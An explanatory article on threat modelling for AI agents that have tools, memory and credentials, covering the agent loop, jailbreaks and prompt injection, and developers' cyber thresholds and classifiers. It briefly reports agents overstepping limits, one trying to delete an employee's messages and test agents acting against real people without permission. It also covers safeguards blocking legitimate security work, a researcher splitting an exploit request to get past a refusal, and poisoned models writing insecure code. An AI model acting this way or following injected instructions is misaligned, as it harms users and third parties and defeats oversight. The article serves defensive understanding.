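# Threat modelling for general-purpose AI models with tools, memory and credentials

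## What a threat model is, and what turns a model into an agent

A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which routes an attack could take. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because no defence works against everything. *SSL and TLS*, Rescorla's textbook on internet encryption, gives the example of papers in an unbreakable safe. Someone who has hidden a video camera in the office can still read the papers whenever the owner takes them out.

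Threat models are hard to write for general-purpose AI models, which are trained for no single task and can take on new tasks from instructions alone. The main examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The same model can review a program for mistakes, look for ways to break into it, sort someone's mail or run a server. Companies also connect these models to files, passwords and other software, and each connection gives an attacker a new target or a new way in.

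### The parts of a threat model

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues analysed a spam filter that learns from example messages. They start from assets, the things worth protecting, which for a mail system are roughly the recipient's inbox and their ability to get ordinary mail. Two security goals follow: keeping attackers away from the assets and preventing attackers from disrupting normal operation. Spam that gets through violates the first goal, and a genuine message that the filter blocks violates the second.

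An attacker may want a security system to let spam through, or to block legitimate traffic. As an example of the second, Barreno and colleagues imagine an unscrupulous merchant who gets a system to block traffic to a competitor's web shop.

Designers also need to consider what attackers know and can do. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, divide the attacker's knowledge into parts that a designer can check one at a time: the training data, the features the filter looks at, the learning method, the finished filter's settings, and any feedback about which messages got through. Ability means how much of the filter's input the attacker controls and how far they can change it. A spammer can reword a message freely, but it still has to sell something. Barreno and colleagues recommend overestimating the attacker when the designer is unsure.

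Last come the routes, and their examples cover four:

- The attacker sends harmless mail built from the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them when it next retrains. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell these apart.
- The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail.
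- The attacker leaves the training alone and disguises the spam, for instance by swapping telltale words for synonyms.
- The attacker sends out a huge spam run with the victim's address in the "From" line. Bounced messages and angry replies then bury the victim's real mail.

A threat model also defines which threats are out of scope. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) discusses the internet's standard threat model, which assumes that an attacker controls nearly all communication between two computers but has not broken into either of them. Protecting communication when one of the computers is already compromised is extraordinarily difficult, so the designers of internet protocols mostly don't try, though they can limit the damage. For similar reasons, the designer of a spam filter might leave out the real threat of a thief with the mail server's password, because a filter is the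 wrong defence against it.

An engineer can write all of this down once, though it will need revising. Spammers change their wording and designers retrain the filter, which Biggio and colleagues describe as an arms race. Practitioners also dislike treating any threat model as finished. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen of them reduce the job to four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", and the rest ask how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. They also say they value continuous refinement over a single delivery. Threat models need refining because adding detail to a system creates new lines of attack, according to the *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. For a spam filter, the revisions are mostly small. It reads a message and returns a verdict, so the answer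 to "What are we working on?" hardly changes. For a general-purpose model, that question has no fixed answer, and the answers to the other three depend on it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Everything else it appears to do comes from a wrapper (also called a harness), the software that passes text to the model, runs the tools the model calls, and returns the results. A tool is a function the model can call through the wrapper, such as one that reads a file or sends a message. A model becomes an agent when its wrapper lets it take several actions in a row towards a goal.

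*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes essentially the same procedure as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which is about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

1. The user types a request. The wrapper sends it to the model along with a list of the available tools, with a description of each one and the inputs it takes.
2. The model produces either an ordinary reply or a specially structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
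3. If the output is a tool request, the wrapper recognises it and runs the tool, often without notifying the user.
4. The wrapper adds the result, as text, to the end of everything it has sent so far, and sends the whole lot back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces an ordinary reply. The wrapper shows this to the user and waits.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first outputs a request to run a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the contents of the README to the prompt, and queries the model again. The turn eventually ends with a message telling the user that the diagram has been added. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and that its main product is often the changed files on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

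The model never runs anything on its own. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, explains that a Claude model emits a request, which either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. For a tool the developer has written, the model receives the description and the result but never the code. The developer's code therefore determines whether a request to delete a file actually deletes one.

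This arrangement also lets developers add tools without retraining the model, because the tool list is part of the prompt. To add a tool, a developer writes the function and a short description, which the model uses as it would any other instruction. One of the Codex tools that Bolin lists is a weather service that a user has added. Its entry consists of a name, the description "Get weather alerts for a US state", and two numbers for the model to supply, latitude and longitude.

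Training on a particular tool still helps. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with a few standard tools, including ones for shell commands, text editing and memory, and Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A new tool may therefore work less well than a familiar one, but it can work on the day someone adds it. That person often has no connection with the company that trained the model, and can add the tool long after the company has finished its testing.

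### Memory, credentials and trust boundaries

The loop keeps a record of the current conversation but carries nothing over to the next. Memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. GitHub (2026), a company that hosts code for software projects, describes one design in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Its coding agents have a tool for saving memories. If the agent that reviews code notices that a version number has to match in three different files, it can call this tool to save the fact, the reason it matters, and the exact lines that support it. When an agent next starts work on the same project, the wrapper fetches the most recent records and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on them. Memory in this design therefore needs only an additional tool and more text in the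 prompt.

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the agent may act. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts credentials and memory among the parts of an agent that persist from task to task. Both are often stored in ordinary files on the user's device. A tool typically runs with the agent's privileges, so it can open those files whether or not it needs them.

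Memory and credentials both add trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A spam filter's most important boundary is where outside mail comes in. An agent can have boundaries where a web page enters the prompt, where the model's request reaches the wrapper, where last week's notes enter today's session, and where a token reaches another company's server, with parties on either side that distrust each other. These boundaries are not always where a user would guess. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area with limits on files and network access, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

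In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program or input that uses it. If a program doesn't check how long a message is, the missing check is a vulnerability, and an overlong message that lets a stranger take control of the program is an exploit. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also use "vulnerability" for weaknesses in AI systems, including weaknesses in how someone has connected or operated them. They distinguish a vulnerability from a risk, which also includes how likely and how bad the harm would be.

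Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use capability, meaning that it helps a program's owners fix its flaws and also helps attackers exploit them.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse two ways of making a model misbehave. They differ in who the attacker is.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. Simple methods can work. Rescorla cites researchers who got forbidden answers from a variety of models by rewriting their requests as poems. In another of his examples, the user asks for help with a novel about a persuasive ticket company employee, and after a few exchanges the model writes an email asking a fan for credit card details.

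In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the user is usually a victim. For example, a reviewer might ask a model to rate a scientific paper from 1 to 10, not knowing that the paper's author has included a line telling the model to always give it a 10. Rescorla reports that a researcher found similar hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site in 2025, though it is unclear how well they worked. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the paper reach the model as a single stream of text. Wrappers put markers between the parts, but these don't reliably stop the model from treating the paper's text as instructions.

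Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people use one term for the other. He had coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text with untrusted text. Usage still varies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, and they call the third-party version "indirect". For a threat model, the important thing is to identify the attacker correctly, since the user is the suspect in a jailbreak but needs protecting from a third-party prompt injection.

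### A code-review assistant in four stages

To compare different views of the problem, suppose a company has an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, do part of its code review, and the assistant gains abilities in four stages. The company's programmers keep their code and its history in a repository. Someone who wants to change the code submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which is reviewed before it goes in.

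1. The assistant is chat only. A programmer pastes in some code and reads the reply. Even here, the programmer may be pasting code that somebody else wrote.
2. The assistant gets tools that read proposed changes, run the project's tests and post comments. Text from outside contributors now reaches the model without anyone pasting it, and running the tests means running the contributors' code.
3. The assistant gets memory across sessions. What it stores while reviewing one change can affect how it reviews another, weeks later.
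4. The assistant gets a token that can write to repositories. It can now alter the code that it used only to comment on.

The model's weights are the same at every stage, and only the deployment changes. A deployment is the model together with the software, data, permissions and users around it in one particular use.

Real products have moved in this direction, though less neatly. GitHub sells such a reviewer as part of Copilot. For a time it could only comment, and GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* stated that its reviews did not count towards the approvals a change needs. GitHub described the reviewer's memory in January 2026. In March, a version that calls tools to examine the wider repository became generally available, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Since September, administrators have been able to let it approve changes, an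 option that is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This is fairly close to stage four, although approving a change is not the same as writing one.

A threat model for such an assistant could focus on the deployment, the model or the user. One view is that the assistant needs a new threat model at every stage of deployment, and that the people who build and run it are best placed to write one. Another is that the model's developer should work out before release what the most dangerous users could do with it, because a model that can find a flaw in a colleague's code can also find one in a stranger's, even when it can only chat. Others would start with the user, because the same question about the same code can come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning a break-in.

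These approaches can be combined, but each has a difficult case. A threat model for the deployment has to cover an attacker who needs nothing beyond stage one. A developer who writes a threat model for the model itself has to anticipate an access token that a customer will add a year later. Checking the user's identity leaves open what to do about an attacker who never logs in and only writes a comment in a file the assistant will read.

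## The view that threats belong to the deployment, not the model

On this view, nobody can write a useful threat model for a language model alone, because the harm it could do depends on what people connect it to and what they use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in *AI safety is not a model property*. They write mainly about misuse, from phishing to cheating on homework, and compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things.

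### The argument from missing context

Their argument has four steps, and one of their examples, a phishing email, illustrates all of them.

1. Whether a piece of text does harm depends on its context. A phishing email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click a link. Plenty of honest emails do the same.
2. The model often lacks that context. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, or the attachment, and the model that writes the email sees neither.
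3. An attacker can keep it that way. There is no need to show the model a fake login page to get a persuasive email out of it.
4. A fix in the model alone therefore fails in both directions. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse ordinary emails too, including marketing. If it writes ordinary emails, it will also write phishing emails.

None of this requires a jailbreak, since the attacker only asks for things the safeguards allow. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and the attacker could add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

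Their main advice is to defend the places where attacks arrive. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also see some value in companies that host models reviewing an account's past activity. An analyst who can examine hundreds of requests, and perhaps compare them with a real attack, has an easier job than a safeguard that must judge each request as it arrives. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model before its release, but change its purpose. Testers will always find that people can misuse a model, so they should instead investigate what attackers will soon be able to do, early enough for defenders to prepare.

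The claim that the model lacks context is weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake page and sends the messages sees most of the attack. To hide the purpose, an attacker would have to split the job into innocent-looking pieces, and that doesn't always work. The security engineer Niels Provos describes an attempt in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He had found a serious flaw in a widely used software library and wanted a working exploit to confirm how severe it was. A Claude model refused to write one, so he broke the work into seven steps. The model completed two and then refused to continue.

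Provos was trying to get the flaw fixed, so his case is also an example of a safeguard blocking legitimate work. As he points out, a well-resourced attacker could have avoided the refusal by using an uncensored open-weight model. (An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.)

### Five parties and an unpredictable model

Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on malicious users, but Rescorla sees a wider problem. Many AI systems involve at least five kinds of party that have reason to distrust each other, and any one of them can make the whole system misbehave:

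- The model provider can misuse the data that customers send it, or return false answers.
- Sources of training data, such as websites, can plant material that changes how the model behaves. Rescorla cites one successful attack that needed only 250 planted examples.
- Customers can try to get forbidden help out of the model, for instance with a biological weapon.
- External data, such as an email or a document, can carry a prompt injection.
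- External systems that the model calls through its tools can send back false results, or a prompt injection of their own.

The person with the most to lose may not be a customer. Rescorla describes software that records a medical appointment and writes up the notes. It involves a patient, a health care provider, a transcription company, a model provider and the company that runs the medical records system. Even if the transcription company runs the model on its own machines, it and the records company still get access to the patient's data. Yet the health care provider, not the patient, has the relationship with the transcription company.

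The other difficulty Rescorla raises is that even the designers of an AI system can't reliably predict its behaviour. Ordinary software follows rules its programmers wrote, so its behaviour in normal use, including its bugs, is largely predictable. A trained model can behave badly on an input very similar to ones it handled well in training, and many models give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave correctly in use than it is for a conventional program. Things can also go wrong without an attacker. Rescorla mentions an AI agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety and alignment.

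### One model in four deployments

Suppose a developer releases a capable open-weight model, and four parties start with the same weights. One company offers the model as a public chatbot. Another uses it for the code-review assistant at stage two, where it reads proposed changes and runs tests. A third company builds it into a mail agent, and the fourth party is an attacker who downloads a copy.

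| Deployment | What needs protecting | Attacker | Route | Worst outcome | The user is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | People outside the conversation | A user | A jailbreak, or a request that looks harmless | Detailed help with a serious attack | a possible attacker |
| Code-review assistant | The company's code and secrets | An outside contributor | Instructions hidden in a proposed change, or hostile code that runs with the tests | The company accepts a change that contains a back door, or its secrets leak | the protected party |
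| Mail agent | The user's mail | Anyone who can send the user an email | Instructions hidden in a message | The agent forwards private mail to a stranger | the protected party |
| Open-weight copy on an attacker's machine | Other people's software and systems | The person running the model | A direct request, after removing the safeguards | A working exploit for software that millions of people use | the attacker |

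A safeguard that suits one row can be useless in another. A filter on users' requests makes sense for the chatbot. It does little for the mail agent, whose user only asks for a summary, because the danger is in the mail itself. An attacker running the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. They can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights. According to Rescorla, this is relatively easy to do by retraining, with little loss of ability, and uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available.

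*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. After that, no threat model written by the people responsible for the model can constrain the attacker in the last row. That job falls to the people who maintain the software under attack, which is roughly where Narayanan and Kapoor say the defences should go.

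The table is still too simple. An employee could turn the code-review assistant against the company, and a chatbot user who pastes in someone else's document could be harmed by instructions hidden in it. More rows would help, but writing them would require information about the deployment that the model's weights don't contain.

### Why the answer changes with time

Even a complete table would go out of date. If somebody connected the mail agent to a payment service next month, that would add an asset and a new worst outcome. People also discover abilities in models that have been on sale for months, often by building better wrappers.

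Provos's research is an example. He built a wrapper in which one agent decides what to investigate next and sends other agents to do it, while a written journal records what they have tried. Using models that were already publicly available, it found previously unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. One run with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a library. An investigation cost between $30 and $150 with Anthropic's models, and Provos puts GLM at the lower end of that range. Someone who had tested the same models in a plain chat window would probably have underestimated them.

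In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, compared with existing tools. This sort of change has made that judgement look out of date. In AISI's tests, two recent open-weight models had similar hacking abilities to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't know whether it will keep shrinking, but if it stays near its present size, the attacker in the last row of the table gets roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had half a year earlier.

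### AISLE's tests of small models

If the wrapper matters this much, a small model in a good wrapper might be as dangerous as a much larger one. A dispute over this broke out in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company restricted access to the model because of its hacking abilities and publicised several vulnerabilities the model had found. AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested small, cheap models on some of the same flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

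One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. A function copied data from a network message into a 128-byte space that had only about 96 bytes left, without checking that the data would fit. Fort gave eight models just this function, explained that the data's length came from the network, and asked each for a security assessment. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

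The models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Finding it requires recognising that comparing two numbers gives the wrong result when they are about two billion apart. One small model reproduced the full reasoning and another came close. The other six missed essential parts, and one rated the code secure.

A reader then pointed out that one of the successful models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed code. Fort ran six models on the fixed version, three times each. Only one recognised the code as safe every time, and three never did. A tool that flagged safe code this often would give a software project too many false alarms to handle.

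Fort concludes that a company's advantage in this field comes from the system around the model. AISLE sells such a system, so this conclusion is also its sales pitch. But he published the full transcripts, and he acknowledges that the tests show the most these models could be expected to do in a fully autonomous search, because the models received the right function and often a hint.

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested how much this help mattered in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, three of them from leading US labs, the whole file containing each flaw and a simple request to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per file. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 runs, and none explained the flaw completely. The three US models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when given only the function containing it,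 but the OpenBSD flaw remained hard even then.

Fort responded in *System Over Model* by having a wrapper do the narrowing down. His fairly simple scanner works through a codebase one file at a time. It has a cheap model write a short security briefing on the file, sends a second request to look for flaws, and runs several rounds of review to weed out false alarms. Given the entire FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not flag the fixed version in 17 of 18.

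He then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates passed the automatic review. Fort's team checked the 30 or 40 most promising with help from coding assistants, and several were real bugs, including a memory error that was about 26 years old. The model fees for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, were less than $100. But the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's commercial system had discovered earlier.

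In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher who writes as clearbluejar, and who teaches a course on methods like these, repeated part of the experiment. Fort's scanner, running two small open-weight models on about 50 files, at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw with both, but further runs usually found it. False alarms were a bigger problem. One run produced 30 findings, and only one was a real defect, which was not the FreeBSD flaw. clearbluejar then added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, which cut the list from 30 to five with the same weights. When clearbluejar gave this stage the known FreeBSD flaw, the stage kept it five times out of five.

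This is good evidence that testing a model in one wrapper can badly understate what it will do in another, at least for finding flaws. It doesn't show that models are interchangeable, and a smaller model that Provos tried could not run his workflow at all. Models also differ more at writing exploits. Fort's tests covered only reasoning about exploits and ran no code. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined index of benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing. For finding flaws, Epoch could not tell how much of the surge in discoveries came from the model and how much from extra spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. By June even AISLE claimed only to match Mythos at discovery, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*,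 Fort says outright that the claim doesn't extend to exploits.

### What belongs to the model

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within two months in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agrees with much of their essay but rejects its general rule. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the place where people use it. He adds that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind don't help.

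The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and safety training are worth doing, and they accept that a model should refuse some requests whatever the context, such as those for sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but changed the text after a reader objected that a model can't know whether the person in the picture has consented. They added, though, that refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable trade-off for many developers, whereas refusing to write any emails is not. This supports O'Keefe's position, because it means a safeguard in the model can be worthwhile even when it can't tell good uses from bad, provided that the good uses it blocks don't matter much. Refusals are much harder to get right for code review because the good uses they would block matter a great deal.

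A more serious objection concerns what a model does unprompted. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on the safety of the most advanced AI models tends to look at issues that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. If a model tends to deceive its users or get round restrictions, all four deployments in the table inherit that tendency. Four companies that each test only their own product might all miss a behaviour that shows up rarely.

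Two of the parties on Rescorla's list, a website that plants training data and a dishonest provider, can also do damage before any deployment exists, by changing the model's weights. Rescorla gives the example of a coding model trained to write insecure code only when it works for particular organisations. Every copy of that model would have the flaw, even though the harm would appear only where those organisations use it.

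In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. No outside attacker had to trick the agents, so a threat model that listed only attackers would have left this behaviour out. But the test conditions let the agents reach anyone, and the same behaviour would have done much less damage in a closed network.

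Rescorla advises treating the model in an agent as fully malicious, so that the main limit on the damage is what the wrapper allows it to do. This works without knowing the model's real tendencies, and it also covers prompt injection and honest mistakes. But restricting an agent makes it less useful, because it needs some power to act on its user's behalf. A company deciding how much power to give an agent would still want to know how often the model misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, saying that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection than to misuse.

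The view works well as a rule for writing threat models, because assets, attackers and routes all depend on the deployment. It is less convincing as a reason to stop examining models. The company running the code-review assistant can decide which repositories the assistant may touch and whose changes it reads. But the company is poorly placed to find out whether someone poisoned the training data, or how well the model would write exploits in a better wrapper. The model's developer has a much better chance of finding out both.

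## The view that developers can model threats at the level of the model

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can do something about it before anyone else has a copy. On this view, the developer should work out ahead of release what the worst users could do with the model, and build safeguards to match. Many large developers already work roughly this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with published policies of this kind. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

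### Why start with the model

Some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test against a browser with strong defences, the company's model Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit. The exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. Unlike the text of a phishing email, a working browser exploit is useful to an attacker as it stands, whether it came from a public chatbot, a code-review assistant or a mail agent. Defenders sometimes want exploits too, as Provos did, but far fewer people need an exploit than need help with an email, so refusing to write exploits turns away fewer people with a legitimate need.

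The developer can also run tests that its customers can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards at all. Someone who buys access to the finished product never sees that version. Developers often test for hacking ability at three points, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): before adding safeguards, to find out the most the model can do; after adding them, to see how much they help; and as close to release as possible, to catch late changes. If the results are bad, only the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so its account is the developers' own.)

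A fix by the developer reaches every customer at once. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which led the US government to temporarily put the model under export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 didn't have to write their own filter or even know about the problem.

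A fix like this doesn't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but that is also a reason to do the work early. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, as AISI points out, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse comes before release.

### From an attacker to a threshold

The Forum describes a method for writing these threat models, which goes roughly like this:

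1. Pick a severe outcome, such as an attack on a power grid. Past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware, are one source of ideas.
2. Name an attacker, and state what skills, tools and money they have.
3. Write out the kill chain, the sequence of steps the attacker has to complete.
4. Find the bottlenecks, the steps where this attacker would probably get stuck.
5. Measure the uplift at those steps, meaning how much further the model takes the attacker than the tools already available.
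6. Set a threshold, a level of ability or harm that triggers further safeguards.

Suppose the attacker is a criminal with little technical skill who wants to lock a hospital out of its files. The criminal has to get into one computer, move from it to the hospital's servers, and run a program that encrypts the files. If ready-made encryption programs are easy to get but the criminal can't move between computers, the developer should test most carefully whether the model helps with that step. One way is a controlled trial in which some novices attempt the step with the model and others with only a search engine.

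The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers that sign it to write scenarios for each serious risk they identify, describing how the model could lead to the harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, lists four risks that developers always assess: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes enabling more people to carry out attacks and making attacks more damaging.

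METR's template includes a sample threshold for cyber offence, which the code doesn't prescribe. A model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer then has to protect the model's weights against most thieves and check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

Under the template, the developer also considers tools, the number of users and a lack of oversight, and runs light tests before giving a model new tools. So a threat model at this level can account for deployments, at least in broad terms. The developer of the model behind the code-review assistant could foresee that some customers will let the model write to repositories, but couldn't know which repositories, or who could supply text for the model to read.

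### Thresholds in practice

Most developers' cyber thresholds come down to two worries, according to the Forum: that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it will carry out whole attacks by itself. The details vary a good deal. Google DeepMind's threshold, as of January 2026, was enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

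- It can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and confirmed on September 1 that it had. Between the two announcements, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities first. The model went on general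 release on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. The definition also assumes a deployment, because OpenAI describes Critical as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". The tests therefore measure the model inside a capable wrapper, and a better wrapper might have put an earlier model over the threshold.

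By contrast, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for catastrophic risks, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for hacking. Yet cyber is the biggest driver of change in the company's August risk report, according to a rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the lack of a hacking threshold odd. Anthropic does assess cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a California law.

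The disagreement is partly about what counts as severe, which testing a model can't settle. The Forum admits that developers also haven't agreed what "significant" uplift means. Their thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, with little on well-funded state hackers, who could do the most harm. It's also unclear how to compare a model that helps each of 10,000 novices a little with one that helps a single attacker a lot.

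### Anthropic's four categories

A threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, but the developer must still decide which requests to block. Anthropic published a detailed answer for Fable 5 in July 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The main difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers that sort cyber requests into four categories. The last column of this table gives an example request to the code-review assistant for each category.

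| Category | Intended treatment | Anthropic's examples | A request to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block everything | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, getting past antivirus software | Hide a back door in this update |
| High-risk dual use | Block, until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Write a program that uses this flaw to take over the server |
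| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Look for common vulnerabilities in this file |
| Benign use | Allow | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws | Add the missing length check |

Anthropic says that every security skill is dual-use. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits this because attackers gain far more from it. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, is harder to classify. It looks the same as a real attack, but differs in who is doing it and whether they have permission. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise this as the missing context. For now, Anthropic blocks penetration testing for everyone on Fable 5, and plans to make exceptions later for verified users.

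The rule for finding vulnerabilities depends on whether other widely available models can find the same flaw. This makes sense as policy, since blocking a search that any attacker could run elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. But the rule is awkward to apply to a single request, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody finds it. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, and Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

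### The safety margin and the fallback

Classifiers make mistakes, and users can trick them, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. As a result, they block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the user reaches something inside the margin, which was probably harmless. Anthropic puts the jailbreak that Amazon reported in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes further and unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic doubts that any developer can completely rule out universal jailbreaks.

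When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions could still include many wrong blocks, because malicious requests are presumably rare.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a hundred is malicious, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. For half of the blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block no more than about one harmless request in 10,000.

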